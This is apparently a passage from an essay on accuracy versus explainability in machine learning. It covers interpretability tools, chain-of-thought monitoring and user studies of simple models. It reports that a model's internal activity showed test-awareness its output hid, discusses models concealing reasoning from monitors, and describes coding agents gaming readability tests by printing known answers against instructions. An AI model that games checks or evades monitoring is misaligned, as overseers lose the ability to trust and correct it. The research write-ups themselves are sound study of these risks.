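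Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to close this gap completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but has shifted over the past year towards research it expects to help with safety within 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda had led the work that decoded the modular addition network.

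A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a network's activity at each token as a combination of a few features from a long list. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, and this volume is one obstacle to a full account of the network's activity. Researchers in the company's fellowship programme therefore averaged the activity over a whole message before finding its features. If 50 features are active at each of 200 tokens, this reduces 10,000 activations to about 50.

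A language model acting as judge preferred the shorter description as an account of the whole message 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right message from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the shorter description and 95% with the longer one. The averaging had removed details such as particular phrases.

Another approach is to translate internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns the numbers inside the original model into a written description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards more accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about the original activity.

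Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, but its written output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to confirm such findings with other methods, because nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true or even readable. As with the concept bottlenecks for images, a description might carry information in a form that a reader would misunderstand. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

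In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. His main example is the image network GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep layers learn, so a change made for performance would also have improved readability.

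Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and other evidence supports parts of it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes related work by Cammarata's company, Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. According to the post, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

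Even if every neuron had a clear label, the model as a whole would be too large for a person to work through. In Lipton's terms, it would be decomposable but not simulatable. The labels could still help trace a particular fault, which is closer to what the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind now want.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses these steps as input when it produces the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends reading the steps to detect intended misbehaviour. It also warns that this method misses some cases and may stop working as developers change how they train models.

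Written steps are most informative when the model can't solve the problem without them. To multiply 17 by 24, a weak model might need to write 340 and 68 before adding them to get 408, and a reader could spot a mistake in either number. A model that can do the multiplication internally might write only the answer, or write steps that didn't influence it.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and that reading a model's reasoning worked better than watching its actions alone. Extra reasoning steps also often help a model solve a problem, so they can improve both accuracy and explainability.

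Better pretraining seems to make language models less explainable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability.

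The newest models fit this pattern, in that better prediction itself appears to weaken an explanation people rely on, the model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence is indirect. OpenAI calls the ability to solve problems without written reasoning an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model, and a model with this ability may still write accurate steps.

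OpenAI's other proxy was how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, since a model with more control might hide more. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were bad at this. Larger models were somewhat better, but control fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. The November study found that both reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text written by other models can increase control. The effect of training after pretraining therefore probably depends on how developers do it.

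Developers can also train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. This stage made reasoning more monitorable in three models where other training had made it less so, which suggests that at least some of the lost explainability can be recovered. In models without such damage, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But reasoning that only stated the answer would also make the output easy to predict, so a high score on this measure doesn't guarantee that a reader can follow how the model reached its answer.

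## Do people understand simpler models better?

Most comparisons of accuracy with explainability use a model's size or type as a stand-in for how well people understand it. Kruschel and colleagues, for instance, rated their models' readability themselves, and the tests of how well people understand image networks covered only single units. Other researchers have given people a whole model and measured what they could do with it.

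### Pricing apartments with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. One version of the model used only two of the eight recorded facts about each apartment:

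price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version of the model used all eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the numbers in the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

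In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and were then tested on twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The group that saw the two-input formula guessed the predictions best, while the group that saw the eight-input formula did worst, behind even the groups that saw no formula.

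Being able to anticipate the model did not change how people used its predictions. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula followed the predictions no more closely than people given the eight-input model as a black box. The experiment was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Following the model more closely would have helped participants, because its predictions were more accurate on average than their own estimates.

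A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave much the same results.

### Mistakes that the formula made harder to notice

The last two test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input formula predicted a price of $1,516,000 because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, sold for $649,000, while the two-input formula predicted $1,190,000. For this apartment, seeing the formula made no reliable difference to how closely people followed the model.

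The numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the odd layout. Or people who saw the formula may have worked out that the model would predict a high price, then kept their own estimates close to it. People without the formula tended to assume that the model would allow for the layout, so they started from a lower price.

The other two experiments help distinguish between these explanations. In one, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw any model, and seeing the formula no longer made the mistakes harder to correct. In the other, 800 people did not have to guess the model's prediction, which removed the high starting figure. Those who saw the formula still corrected the model's mistakes less, but when an on-screen message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. This supports the idea that the formula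 distracted people.

The participants were not property experts, and they received a fixed payment regardless of their accuracy. People who use a model every day at work might read its formula more carefully.

### Readable models against explained black boxes

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured accuracy and understanding on two public policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. For each problem, 168 people who worked in education or property took a survey.

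Each participant saw one readable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one random forest. Some of the forests came with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Participants predicted the model's output for one student or house and named the input that most affected its outputs overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

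On average, people did about as well with the black boxes as with the readable models on both tasks, and they rated the readable models as significantly more confusing in both surveys. In the housing survey, however, people were best at predicting the output of the forest with SHAP, but without SHAP they were significantly worse at predicting the forest's output than the decision tree's.

Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information can confuse people, and that the usual ways of displaying readable models have weaknesses. Many participants assumed that a decision tree's most important input was the one used in the top question, or in one at the bottom. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 chose living area as the most important input, 24 chose size above ground and 20 chose the house's grade, so at most 39% can have been right. With the linear regression, 71 of 84 people agreed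 on one answer.

The tasks were probably too easy to reveal how well people understood the models. Every participant, including those given an unexplained forest, saw how important each input was overall, so they could name the most important one without knowing how the model used it. They could also guess from common sense that a student with poor first-year grades was more likely to fail.

The table shows how accurate these models were. Precision is the share of correct cases among the 25% the model ranked highest, which matters when a school or tax office can act on only a quarter of cases.

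| Model that participants saw | Accuracy, students | Precision, students | Accuracy, houses | Precision, houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

Bell and colleagues conclude that there was no direct trade-off and that readable models were not more explainable. They found one large gap in performance, on the housing data, where a boosted-tree model had a precision of 85%, 7 points above the best readable model. But no participant saw that model, so the survey did not measure its explainability.

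### A two-input model that people misread

Many of the comparisons above use logistic regression as the readable model, but its weights are harder to use than they look. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, whose predicted risk is 10%, and Bob, whose predicted risk is 25%. Both want to know how their risk would change if an input with a weight of 1.61 rose by one unit.

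The weight adds 1.61 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e^1.61, or about 5. Alice's odds rise from 0.111 to 0.556, which is a risk of 36%. Bob's rise from 0.333 to 1.667, a risk of 62.5%. The same weight therefore adds 26 percentage points to Alice's risk and 37.5 to Bob's, and only Bob's risk passes 50%.

Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the curve that turns log odds into a probability with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1:

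risk = 0.5 + log odds / 5.2

Increasing the input by one unit then adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk, as long as the result stays between 0% and 100%. Alice's risk goes from 8% to 39%, and Bob's from 29% to 60%.

Dervovic and colleagues tested a logistic regression and a straight-line version of it on 36 skilled participants, using models with only two inputs. They showed each person the weights and some example predictions, then asked how the output would change if one input changed. People could not reliably work this out for the logistic regression and were much more accurate with the straight-line version. The test was harder than it needed to be, because participants weren't told what kind of model the weights belonged to. Someone who knows that a model is logistic can at least look up the formula.

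On public credit and bankruptcy data, the straight line lowered AUC only slightly, typically by 0.003 or less. A small loss is expected because the line changes the model's ranking of people only where it cuts off at 0 or 1. The predicted probabilities became somewhat less reliable, which matters more to a lender who uses them to set interest rates. The additive models for pneumonia also add up log odds, so a doctor reading their curves faces the same difficulty.

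### Longer rules can be more convincing

People may also prefer a longer explanation. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish how well people can apply a model from how plausible they find it. They showed online workers 158 pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. In one pair, one rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, while the other used four properties of its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The two rules in a pair usually covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally accurate.

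The table gives the correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility, from 1,002 judgements. Zero means no relation, and a positive number means that people preferred longer rules.

| Subject of the rules | Correlation | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | – |
| Films | −0.01 | – |

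The check addressed a possible misreading of "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, so some people may think that adding a condition with "and" makes a rule cover more cases, when it can only cover fewer. Among new participants who had to pass questions on this point, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, although there were only ten pairs of mushroom rules.

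In a further test, Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how many films each rule covered and what share it got right. People preferred rules with a higher share correct but ignored the number of films. One rule was right for 52% of the 995 films it covered, and a longer one for 53% of 55. With only 55 films, the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points, so the one-point difference is not meaningful. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and fit them more closely, so people who ignore the number of cases may favour rules that overfit.

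None of this shows that longer rules are easier to apply. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people made more mistakes and took longer with larger models. They also cite a study in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short, so a model can be easy to follow and still leave out what an expert expects to see.

### Models designed for AI readers

The reader of a model may now be an AI agent that analyses data. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex invent new kinds of tabular-data model that other AI systems could read. An agent wrote a program that fits a model and prints a description of it. It then received two scores and revised the program, often repeating this dozens of times.

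The two scores were prediction error on 65 datasets and the share of tests that a language model, GPT-4o, passed using only a printed description of the predictive model. In one test, the description was the equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, and GPT-4o had to work out the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, which is 5.97. In other tests, it had to identify which inputs matter or find the value of an input that would produce a given output.

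Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests. The agents could use 43 while they worked, and the researchers held back the other 157. The table compares three of the 467 new models with two existing ones. The prediction rank runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and is averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Prediction rank | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (pretrained network) | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (new) | 0.19 | 71% |
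| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (new) | 0.36 | 80% |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS (new) | 0.58 | 73% |
| Linear regression | Between 0.60 and 0.82 | 69% |

The existing models showed a clear trade-off, which the new ones seem to mostly avoid. In one run, the new models also did well on 16 datasets that the agents had not used.

But some agents gamed the readability tests, in effect overfitting to them. Several models, mostly from Codex on its highest effort setting, scored far better on the 43 known tests than on the 157 held-out ones. The researchers inspected these models and found that many printed the answers to the known tests in their descriptions, although the instructions had forbidden this.

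The held-out tests did not detect a subtler problem, which is that HingeEBM prints a linear equation but can add a correction from a hidden additive model to its predictions. In one example, an input's true effect had a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it, but the printed equation gave a slope of 1.54 everywhere. When the input is −2, the equation subtracts about 3.1, while the true effect subtracts 0.6. The hidden model corrects the prediction, but the printed equation remains wrong. TeacherStudentRuleSpline also predicts with one model and describes another.

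Some models' hidden parts make the gains look larger than they are. The researchers measured accuracy on the 65 datasets but readability on artificial data, most of it generated from short formulas, so a model can be simple enough to describe in the readability tests but rely on its hidden part in the accuracy tests. WinsorizedSparseOLS, a linear regression on at most eight inputs with extreme values trimmed, has no hidden part, and it improved only slightly on ordinary linear regression.

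The scores also depend on which language model acts as the reader. With the stricter GPT-5.4 answering the 43 known tests, HingeEBM passed only 50%. When the agents worked with GPT-5.4 as the reader from the start, their most readable models passed 71% to 73% of the held-out tests, compared with 69% for linear regression. Singh and colleagues did not test whether people could read any of the new models.

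### What size measures, and the case for small models

Size is a reasonable guide to how well people understand models of the same type, but a poor guide across types. People predicted the output of the two-input apartment formula much better than that of the eight-input one. Yet they misread a logistic regression with two inputs, and in one survey they did as well with a random forest and a summary as with a tree. A study that reports a trade-off between accuracy and the number of rules or inputs has therefore measured the accuracy lost by making a model smaller, which may differ from the accuracy lost by making it understandable.

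Defenders of small models, such as Rudin, can reply that these experiments tested people who had only a few minutes with each model. People can also check a small model in full before it is used. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by reading their own formula and seeing that it put too high a price on extra bathrooms. The formula gives a price of $1,140,000 for a 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, which a reader can discover without sales data. They say this analysis would have been harder with a black box.

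An approximate explanation does not allow the same check. Someone who approved HingeEBM's printed equation would have approved a formula that does not always match the model's predictions. Bell and colleagues' participants could often predict a forest's output in typical cases, but that would not help them much to find the rare cases where it goes wrong.

The reply is convincing for models as small as the apartment formula, if the person checking knows what the numbers mean. It is weaker for a model as large as the hospital readmission model, which nobody could check in full.
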